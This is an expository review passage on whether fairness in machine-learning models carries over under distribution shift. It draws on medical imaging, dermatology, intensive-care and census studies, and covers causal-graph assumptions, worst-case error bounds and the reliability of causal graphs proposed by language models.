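In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the published version of their chest X-ray study, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on one collection of X-rays and tested them on five others. For 16 combinations of task and protected attribute, they checked whether models with smaller gaps in missed diagnoses on the original data also had smaller gaps on the new data. The correlation was 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for gaps by sex and race in detecting collapsed lungs. It was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations. Overall performance carried over much more reliably.

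In one example, a model for recognising X-rays with no abnormality wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate in the CheXpert collection. On another collection, MIMIC-CXR, the error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

On average, choosing the model whose internal representation contained the least information about patients' demographics gave a smaller gap elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. The best training method was one that keeps group information out of the representation. A similar independence penalty did badly in Makar and D'Amour's experiment, where only the correlation between sex and disease changed, whereas these collections differed in many ways at once.

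### Finding out what has shifted

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, developed a way to find out which parts of the data have changed. They add the environment to the causal graph as a variable S. An arrow from S to another variable means that this variable's distribution, given its causal parents, differs between the two environments. The graph then shows which properties of a model carry over:

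- The error rate for a given input carries over if that input implies the same label probabilities in both environments.
- The independence gap carries over if the inputs have the same distribution within each group.
- The separation gap carries over if the inputs have the same distribution among people with the same group and label. Hospital B violates this condition.

To look for an arrow from S to, say, the skin condition, whose parents in their graph are age and sex, they proceed as follows:

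1. Train a classifier to predict from age and sex which environment a patient came from.
2. Use its output to weight the patients so that age and sex have the same distribution in both environments.
3. Compare the weighted frequency of the condition in the two environments with a t-test.
4. Repeat this on random resamples of the data and combine the results.

An image has too many dimensions for such a test, so they compared the outputs of a model trained to diagnose from the images. When they compared random samples of the same data, the procedure reported a difference roughly 5% of the time, as it should. When they removed some young patients with acne, the procedure detected the changes in age and acne and correctly found no change in the images.

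Their first application was a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, trained on 12,024 adult cases from a remote dermatology service in two American states. They tested it on cases from a similar service in Colombia and from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table shows how often the correct condition was among the model's top three guesses.

| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
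|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

The largest gap between age groups was about 1 point in the American data, 13 in Colombia and 21 in Australia and New Zealand. The model scored 85.3% on the 544 children in the Colombian data, higher than on any adult group, even though it was trained only on adults. A lack of training data from an age group is therefore not enough to explain the gaps.

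The tests found that everything in the graph had shifted between the United States and Colombia. The Colombian patients were older. Three of the 27 categories of skin condition differed in frequency after adjusting for age and sex. The photographs also differed between patients with the same condition, age and sex in the two countries. For example, older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, had a median of three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data, though the Colombian figure comes from only 18 cases.

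The other application used records from a Boston hospital to predict whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the 17,641 patients in general units, kept the rest for tuning and testing, and then tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from about 1 point to 2.7. The gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, but the patients affected changed. Accuracy for those aged 45 to 64 rose from 78.8% to 83.2%, from well below that of the best-served group to within a point of it.

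Demographics, existing illnesses and treatments had all shifted. The tests found no direct effect of the unit on laboratory results or length of stay, but this is weak evidence that there was none. A classifier could use the other variables to tell the two kinds of unit apart 87% of the time, so few patients were comparable and the tests had little power. The likely common cause of the shifts is the reason for admission, which was not one of the model's inputs.

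*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a more detailed diagnosis that tests whether any subgroup had a large change in performance, and then whether a shift in a few particular variables is enough to explain that change.

### Why several shifts at once are hard to correct

Many correction methods assume that one part of the graph has shifted and the rest has not. If only the mix of ages changes, enforcing separation in the training hospital can be enough. If only prevalence changes, a hospital can estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled data and adjust the model.

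The test from the start of this section shows how this adjustment can go wrong. It flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in hospital A, so if it flags 24% of a new group, the hospital can infer that 20% of them are ill. Now suppose prevalence in group 2 of hospital B is 40%. Because most cases there are mild, the test detects only 60% of them and flags 30% of the group. The hospital would infer a prevalence of 29% instead of 40%, because the adjustment accounts for a shift in prevalence but not in severity.

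Another approach keeps only the features that satisfy the conditions for fairness to carry over to a new population. In the intensive-care data no feature qualified, so the method would leave the model with no inputs. Treating groups as environments during training doesn't solve the problem either, because it constrains the model only on the populations in the training data.

Schrouff and colleagues also corrected the intensive-care model's predictions after training to satisfy separation across age groups. This cut the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units. In the cardiac units, the gap grew to 11.4 points and the violation of separation tripled, from 0.05 to 0.16. The correction fitted the general units' patients so closely that it made the model less fair in the cardiac units than it was without correction.

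More varied training data did not fix the problem in dermatology. Adding the Australian and New Zealand cases roughly doubled the training set and brought overall accuracy in Colombia closer to accuracy on the training sources. But the gap between age groups there, measured by the model's top guess alone, only went from 11.5 points to 11.4.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, found similarly mixed effects in intensive-care data from 12 American hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy overall and for white and black patients, but almost always reduced it for patients of other ethnicities. Neither a larger share of a group in the training data nor a closer match between the two hospitals' patients reliably predicted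 an improvement for that group.

The difference between the share of a group that the model flagged and the share that was truly positive was a better guide to the error rate. This relationship is partly arithmetic, since a model that flags 30% of a group when 20% are positive must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. Still, it suggests checking whether added data move predictions away from a group's own base rate.

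### When does a gap show a defect in the model?

Developers usually check for unfairness by measuring a model's performance separately for each group. Pfohl and colleagues argue that a gap may arise because the model is poor for one group, or because the groups differ in ways that would make even the best possible model perform unequally. They suggest comparing performance on similar cases from each group, but which cases count as similar depends on how the groups differ.

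| Difference between groups | What stays the same | What to match on |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: different features | The risk for given features | Features |
| Label shift: different prevalence | How the disease looks | True label |
| Outcome shift: different risk for the same features | The distribution of features | Risk score |
| Presentation shift: the disease looks different | Prevalence | Risk score |

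Matching on the true label works only if the group is not an input to the model. Matching on the risk score explains the gap only if the group is an input and the model predicts as well as possible.

In one example of covariate shift, some patients have clear signs, which put their risk of disease at either 10% or 90%, and the best model classifies 90% of them correctly. Others have ambiguous signs, which put their risk at 40% or 60%, and the best model classifies 60% of them correctly. If 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 have clear signs, the model's accuracy is 84% in group 1 and 66% in group 2. No model with the same inputs could do better for either group.

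To check this, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to have the same mix of features as group 2, and compare the model's accuracy on the reweighted population with its accuracy on group 2. Here both are 66%, so the mix of features explains the gap. Patients in group 2 still get worse predictions, and a better diagnostic test for ambiguous cases would help them most. Training the model differently on the same inputs would not fix the problem.

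A bad model can also pass this check. Suppose a model guesses at random for everyone with ambiguous signs. Its accuracy is 82% in group 1 and 58% in group 2, and the gap again disappears after reweighting, even though 66% was achievable in group 2. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that matching cannot distinguish a population difference from a poor fit that affects the same kinds of patients in both groups.

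Under outcome or presentation shift, a model that does not use group membership as an input gives miscalibrated scores for at least some groups, however much data it has. This is a defect, because adding group membership, or preferably the variables it stands in for, would improve the predictions. If the model already uses that information as well as possible, any remaining performance gap between groups arises because one group has more people whose outcome is hard to predict.

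Pfohl and colleagues applied these checks to Californian census data, with race and ethnicity as the groups. When models predicted who had public health insurance, differences in features did not generally explain the gaps between groups, and adding race and ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group. When models predicted income, differences in features explained more of the gaps and the added input helped less. One small group's income scores remained miscalibrated with that input, but not when each group had its own model.

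The dermatology results allow a rough check of the same kind. If only the mix of conditions had changed, accuracy for a given condition and age group would have stayed the same. But for seborrhoeic keratosis, the gap between age groups was 4 points in the American data and 32 in the data from Australia and New Zealand. The changed mix therefore cannot fully explain the wider gaps, though some of these subgroups were small.

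All these comparisons assume that the data represent the population. If a hospital's records omit more of the ill patients in one group than in another, a model can look well calibrated for both groups in the records and still underestimate the risk in the first group. Neither the ordinary report nor the matched comparison would reveal this without outside knowledge of how the records were compiled.

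### Stress-testing fairness practices

Developers also follow general advice, such as leaving out the protected attribute. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, built a tool that tests whether such advice still works when the data change slightly. It takes a dataset and a practice and searches for similar datasets on which the practice has the opposite effect:

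1. Causal discovery algorithms infer a graph from the data. They usually leave some arrows undecided, such as the one between gender and occupation in the Adult income data, so the tool considers every graph that fits.
2. For each graph, the tool estimates the strength of the relationships and produces 1,000 versions with slightly different strengths.
3. It generates artificial people from these models and discards those who differ too much from the people in the real data.
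4. It trains models on the generated datasets with and without the practice, and measures the change in the gap between groups in true positive rates.
5. It then varies the most promising graphs until it finds two datasets that contradict each other or runs out of time.

To simulate a distribution shift, the tool adds a constant to the equation for the label, which makes positive labels more common.

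Few practices held up across six datasets. Leaving out the protected attribute reduced the gap between groups in some generated datasets and increased it in others. Of two methods that correct a model's predictions after training, one uses a different decision threshold for each group and was robust in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and learning algorithm. The other tries to equalise error rates while keeping scores calibrated, and was robust in 2. No setting of the training procedure was reliably fair or unfair.

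The most robust practice was a feature-selection method called SelectFpr, which keeps every feature that has a statistically significant association with the label. After a shift in label frequency in the Adult data, SelectFpr changed the gap by between −0.01 and +0.02, whereas keeping only the top 10% of features changed it by between −0.33 and +0.40. SelectFpr may be stable mainly because it removes few features, since almost all of them pass a significance test in a dataset of 48,842 people. In a dataset of 297 heart patients, it increased the gap by up to 0.12 after a shift.

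The tool searches for the most extreme cases, so these results show that failures are possible but not how common they are. The causal models also assume linear relationships and no hidden common causes. The tool trains new models on each dataset, so it tests whether a practice works when developers apply it again, not whether a finished model stays fair. The results therefore do not contradict Asiaee and Aryan's theorem, which concerns a fixed model.

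Monjezi and colleagues simulate only one kind of distribution shift, a change in how common the positive label is. A practice could pass their test and still fail in hospital B, where the disease may be no more common than before but one group's cases are milder.

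## Can the causal assumptions be checked or weakened?

The guarantees in earlier sections depend on assumptions about how the data arise. Training data can show that some of these assumptions are false, but no amount of it can settle whether the others are true, because rival causal explanations predict exactly the same data.

| Assumption | Can training data contradict it? | What a developer can examine |
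|---|---|---|
| The label depends on the chosen features in the same way in every training environment | Yes | Whether knowing the environment improves predictions |
| Every combination of attribute and label occurs | Yes | The number of examples of each |
| Features and label have no hidden common cause | Not in general | Which known causes the data lack, and how strong their effect would have to be to matter |
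| The causal direction is right | Only in part | The order of events, experiments, and which relationships stay stable |
| New environments change only what the training environments change | No | What will differ in the new setting, and a sample from it if possible |

### Assumptions that data can contradict

A developer can test whether a relationship is the same in every training environment by fitting one model on the chosen features and another that also receives the environment as an input. If the second model predicts better on held-out data, the relationship probably differs between environments. The size of the difference matters more than its statistical significance. With enough data, a formal test will detect that a score of 0.30 means a 29% risk in one hospital and 31% in another, a difference few doctors would care about. Passing the test is weak evidence when there are few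 environments, because a combination of spurious features can look stable by coincidence.

A count shows whether any combination of attribute and label is missing, but a combination can be present and still too rare. In the earlier X-ray example, only 30 of the 1,000 patients were ill men. If a model detects 80% of ill patients of each sex, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for the men and about 5 for the 270 ill women. A count can also miss gaps within a combination, such as a lack of men with mild pneumonia.

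### Assumptions that data cannot settle

Causal direction can be impossible to determine from a single environment. Suppose X has variance 1 and Y = X + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. Or suppose instead that Y comes first, with variance 2, and X = Y/2 + noise, where the noise has variance 1/2. If everything is normally distributed with mean zero, the two models produce identical data, but intervening on X changes Y only in the first. A hidden cause of both variables could also produce the same data.

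Comparing environments gives further clues about causal direction. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cases in which a hidden variable shifts. If it affects only the label, and the label produces the features, the distribution of the features given the label stays the same. If it affects only the features, and the features produce the label, the distribution of the label given the features stays the same. If it affects both, neither distribution has to stay the same. A developer can check which distribution changes less, but inferring causal direction from this assumes that the more stable distribution describes a mechanism. The order of events is often a better guide, as with pneumonia, which comes before the X-ray that shows it.

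Training data cannot show what will change in a future environment, even if developers hold out one training environment at a time. Developers can ask the new hospital about its scanners, referral rules and diagnostic codes, and the answers may at least rule out some assumptions.

### Hidden causes that shift between environments

A small example shows how a shifting hidden cause can mislead a causal predictor, and how a non-causal feature can help. Consider a hidden variable H with variance 1 and a mean m that differs between environments:

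X = H + noise
Y = X + H + noise
W = H + noise with variance 1/4

The other noise terms have variance 1. W neither affects Y nor is affected by it, but it carries information about H. In an environment where H has mean m, the best prediction of Y from X is 1.5X + m/2. The slope exceeds 1 because H tends to be high when X is high, and the intercept changes with m. If W is also available, the best prediction is 7X/6 + 2W/3 + m/6, so the same change in m shifts the intercept by only a third as much.

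The table gives the mean squared errors of three models trained where m = 0.

| Model | New environment with m = 0 | New environment with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal coefficient of X | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Regression on X | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Regression on X and W | 1.17 | 1.42 |

As in Rothenhäusler and colleagues' case of a shifting hidden cause, the causal coefficient does worse than ordinary regression. Adding the non-causal W reduces the error further, but only while the relationship between W and H stays the same. If a new hospital records W on a scale that adds 3 to every value, and H does not shift, the third model's error rises to 5.17.

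Reddy and colleagues offer hidden causes as an explanation for the dispute over tabular data, where models with all the features did best. Their argument uses mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let Φ be the model's representation of the inputs and E the environment. Then

I(Y; Φ) = I(Y; Φ | E) + [I(Φ; E) − I(Φ; E | Y)].

The first term on the right is the information the representation contains about the label within an environment. Reddy and colleagues claim that the bracket is zero when a hidden variable affects both features and label, provided that either all the features cause the label or the label causes all the features. They conclude that a model should learn relationships specific to each environment instead of a single invariant one.

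Their proof for the case where features cause the label uses a second form of the bracket, I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Φ). They argue from the causal graph that the first form cannot be positive and the second cannot be negative, so the bracket must be zero. But the first inequality can fail. Suppose the hidden variable is a state law, in force in one environment and absent in the other, and X and Y each match it 90% of the time. If X has almost no effect of its own on Y, the two are nearly independent within each environment, yet they agree 82% of the time in the pooled data. The bracket is then clearly positive, so the claim does not hold in general.

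This objection does not undermine the weaker claim that proxies for a hidden cause can help. In one of Reddy and colleagues' simulations, a regression on X alone estimated a negative relationship with Y, although the relationship was positive within every environment. IRM gave a similarly wrong result. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean, corrected the sign, and adding a proxy for the hidden variable reduced the error further.

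Their evidence from real data is less clear. On TableShift tasks, boosted trees were 69.9% accurate in new environments with only the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones as well, and 77.0% with all features. Most of the gain therefore came from features that may be causes. Reddy and colleagues also estimated how much the data shifted in eight tasks and took the presence of every kind of shift as a sign of hidden confounding. A change in the label's own mechanism could produce the same pattern. The estimates also look wrong. In seven of the tasks, the estimated shift in the label given the features is about 2, but this is a measure of mutual information with a yes-or-no label, which cannot exceed 1 bit.

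If a developer cannot measure a suspected bias, a sensitivity analysis can show how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, applied this approach to 14 standard fairness datasets and found that even minor biases in the data could undermine a fairness assessment. For example, if a test detects 160 of the 200 people recorded as ill in a group of 1,000, its measured detection rate is 80%. But if 5% of the 800 recorded as healthy are in fact ill, and the test misses them all, the true rate is 160 out of 240, or 67%.

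### Bounding the error instead of assuming invariance

A developer may know that some mechanisms will change but not how. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, calculate how large a classifier's error could then become. Their method needs data from one or more source environments and a selection diagram, which is a causal graph that marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between a source and the target.

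1. Draw the graph, including any hidden common causes, and add the marks. An unmarked variable must have the same equation and the same noise distribution in both environments.
2. Describe every possible mechanism. If X and Y are yes-or-no variables and X affects Y, then Y can respond in only four ways: always yes, always no, the same as X, or the opposite of X. A mechanism is a set of probabilities for these responses.
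3. Keep only the models that reproduce the source data and share the unmarked mechanisms with the target.
4. Among these, find the model in which the classifier's error in the target is highest.

With unlimited data and an exact solution in step 4, the result is the lowest upper bound that the data and the diagram allow. For larger problems, neural networks represent the mechanisms, and gradient-based training searches for the worst case.

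In one of their examples, the label has ten yes-or-no causes. It records whether an odd number of them are "yes", but a hidden variable reverses it 20% of the time. A feature W is a noisy copy of the hidden variable. Another feature, Z, copies the label 90% of the time and W otherwise. The mechanisms of W and the ten causes may change. The last column of the table follows from the equations.

| Features used | Error in the two sources | Error in one possible target | Worst error found by the search | Worst error possible |
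|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% and 4% | 49% | 90% | 100% |
| Causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% | About 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% and 5% | 4% | 5% | 10% |

The safest classifier uses Z, an effect of the label. This classifier is neither the causal predictor nor the most accurate one in the source data, so it is more useful here to know which mechanisms can change than which features are causes.

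The search also underestimated how large the error could be. If W always took the opposite value to the hidden variable, the first classifier would always be wrong. If the number of "yes" causes were also always even, W would always differ from the label, and Z would be wrong whenever it copied W. A gradient-based search can stop before it reaches such a case, so a developer should not treat its result as a guaranteed upper limit on the error.

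Jalaldoust and colleagues also use the search to train classifiers. They generate data from the worst environment found so far, retrain the classifier to do well on all the generated data, and repeat. On Colored MNIST, with a diagram in which only the mechanism for colour could change, the first generated dataset linked green with one label and the second reversed the link. The classifier then learned to use the digit's shape, and its worst-case error was about 25%, the best possible, compared with about 95% for ordinary training and 65% for IRM. Jalaldoust and colleagues say the comparison is not direct, because the other methods could not use the diagram.

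Partial transportability still relies on an untestable assumption about where the marks go on the causal diagram. A missing mark can make the bound too low, and an unnecessary one can make it too loose to be useful. Jalaldoust and colleagues also concede that these diagrams are hard to draw for images and text.

### Fairness with part of the graph

An incomplete causal graph can leave open which features a model may fairly use. Suppose religion, region and income are correlated, but religion doesn't help predict income once we know the region. People may choose where to live partly by religion, and region may then affect income. Or region may affect both income and religion, because people adopt the local faith. Both accounts can produce the same data, but a prediction based on region passes on an effect of religion only in the first. The thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine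 learning* (2021) contains another pair of graphs that fit the same data but lead to different judgements about fairness.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, keep every graph that fits the data and sort the features by whether the protected attribute affects them in all the graphs, only some, or none. Their strict method uses only features that the attribute affects in none of the graphs. A relaxed version also allows those it affects in only some.

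In simulations with ten variables, changing a person's protected attribute changed the prediction by an average of 0.29 for a model that used all the features, 0.02 for the relaxed method and zero for the strict one. The root mean squared errors were 0.62, 1.03 and 1.14, respectively. Zuo and colleagues gave the methods the correct set of graphs, so the results don't include errors from learning the graphs.

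They also proved that no feature is ambiguous if nothing else in the graph affects the protected attribute. That condition is plausible for sex but less so for religion. In data on 395 school pupils, assuming it was enough to identify four features affected by sex: study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Leaving these out along with sex raised the error in predicting grades only from 3.49 to 3.51. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the way people entered the dataset did not distort the data, which may be false for applicants or patients.

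*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) needs even less detail. The user groups related variables, such as all the scores from a physical test, into clusters, and an algorithm learns only the arrows between clusters. The goal is interventional fairness, meaning that setting everyone's protected attribute to a different value would not change the overall distribution of predictions when any features considered legitimate are held fixed.

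To estimate the effect of such an intervention, we have to adjust for the right variables, which depend on the true graph. Chikahara's method lists several candidate sets, at least one of which is right if the method's assumptions hold, and penalises the largest unfairness found with any of them. On a German credit dataset, this reduced measured unfairness from 0.173 to 0.065, while the AUROC hardly changed (0.762 to 0.760). On the Adult data, the method's unfairness was 0.014, compared with 0.015 for two methods that use a graph of individual variables. Chikahara measured unfairness on these datasets with graphs from earlier studies, so the accuracy of the figures depends on those graphs. The penalty accounts for uncertainty about the direction of some arrows, but not for hidden common causes.

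### How reliable are the graphs?

Omitting an arrow from a causal graph is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out any direct effect of one variable on another. In the earlier university example, belonging to the disadvantaged group made an applicant lose 10 points through the entrance test and 10 through advanced courses. If the graph omits the arrow from group to courses, the correction adds back only 10 points, and an audit that uses the same graph doesn't detect the other 10. An unnecessary arrow can instead lead developers to discard useful features, and a reversed arrow can cause either mistake.

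Algorithms that learn causal graphs from data often disagree. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to the same features of the Adult data. Depending on the algorithm, paths relevant to fairness were visible, absent or unresolved. They warn that a finding of "no path identified in this graph" can become "sex does not affect income" by the time it reaches a decision-maker. They recommend recording the assumptions and omissions behind each claim, noting how the result changes under other plausible graphs, and accepting "undetermined" as an answer.

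There is less evidence about experts. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) says that experts' causal graphs are prone to human error and cites research in which small changes to a graph considerably altered fairness estimates. It does not measure how often experts are wrong. Binkyte and colleagues consider combining causal discovery algorithms with language models promising.

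Language models propose too many arrows when they are used as a source of causal graphs. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open-weight models, for every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs, whether the first directly causes the second. On the medical graph Hepar2, the larger models found 59% of the arrows on average, but only 9% of the arrows they proposed were in the published graph.

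The models often correctly identified two variables as related but got the relationship wrong. They wrongly reported a direct effect for 40% of pairs with only an indirect effect and 36% of pairs where the direct effect ran the other way, compared with 28% of other pairs with no direct effect. In more than 80% of the errors on indirect and reversed pairs, the model stated a confidence of at least 80%. Agreement between different prompts or models seemed to be a better guide to accuracy than stated confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

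The published graphs may contain mistakes. Models stronger than the largest one tested, which had 72 billion parameters, may also do better. Among the models tested, larger ones did better on five of the six graphs, but only slightly on most of them, and they did no better on the largest graph, which has 186 variables.

Language models can also do well on well-known graphs by recalling them from memory. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models could reconstruct the standard benchmarks from memory, and questions those benchmarks as a result. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) found that models recalled the variable names of the popular Sachs benchmark much better than those of five others, and excluded Sachs from its main conclusions.

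Developers can test part of a drafted graph against data. If there are no hidden common causes, each missing arrow implies that the two variables it would connect are independent once we know certain others. Kühne and colleagues found the error in their light tunnel's graph this way. The check is less useful for graphs from language models, which tend to have too many arrows and so imply few independences to test.
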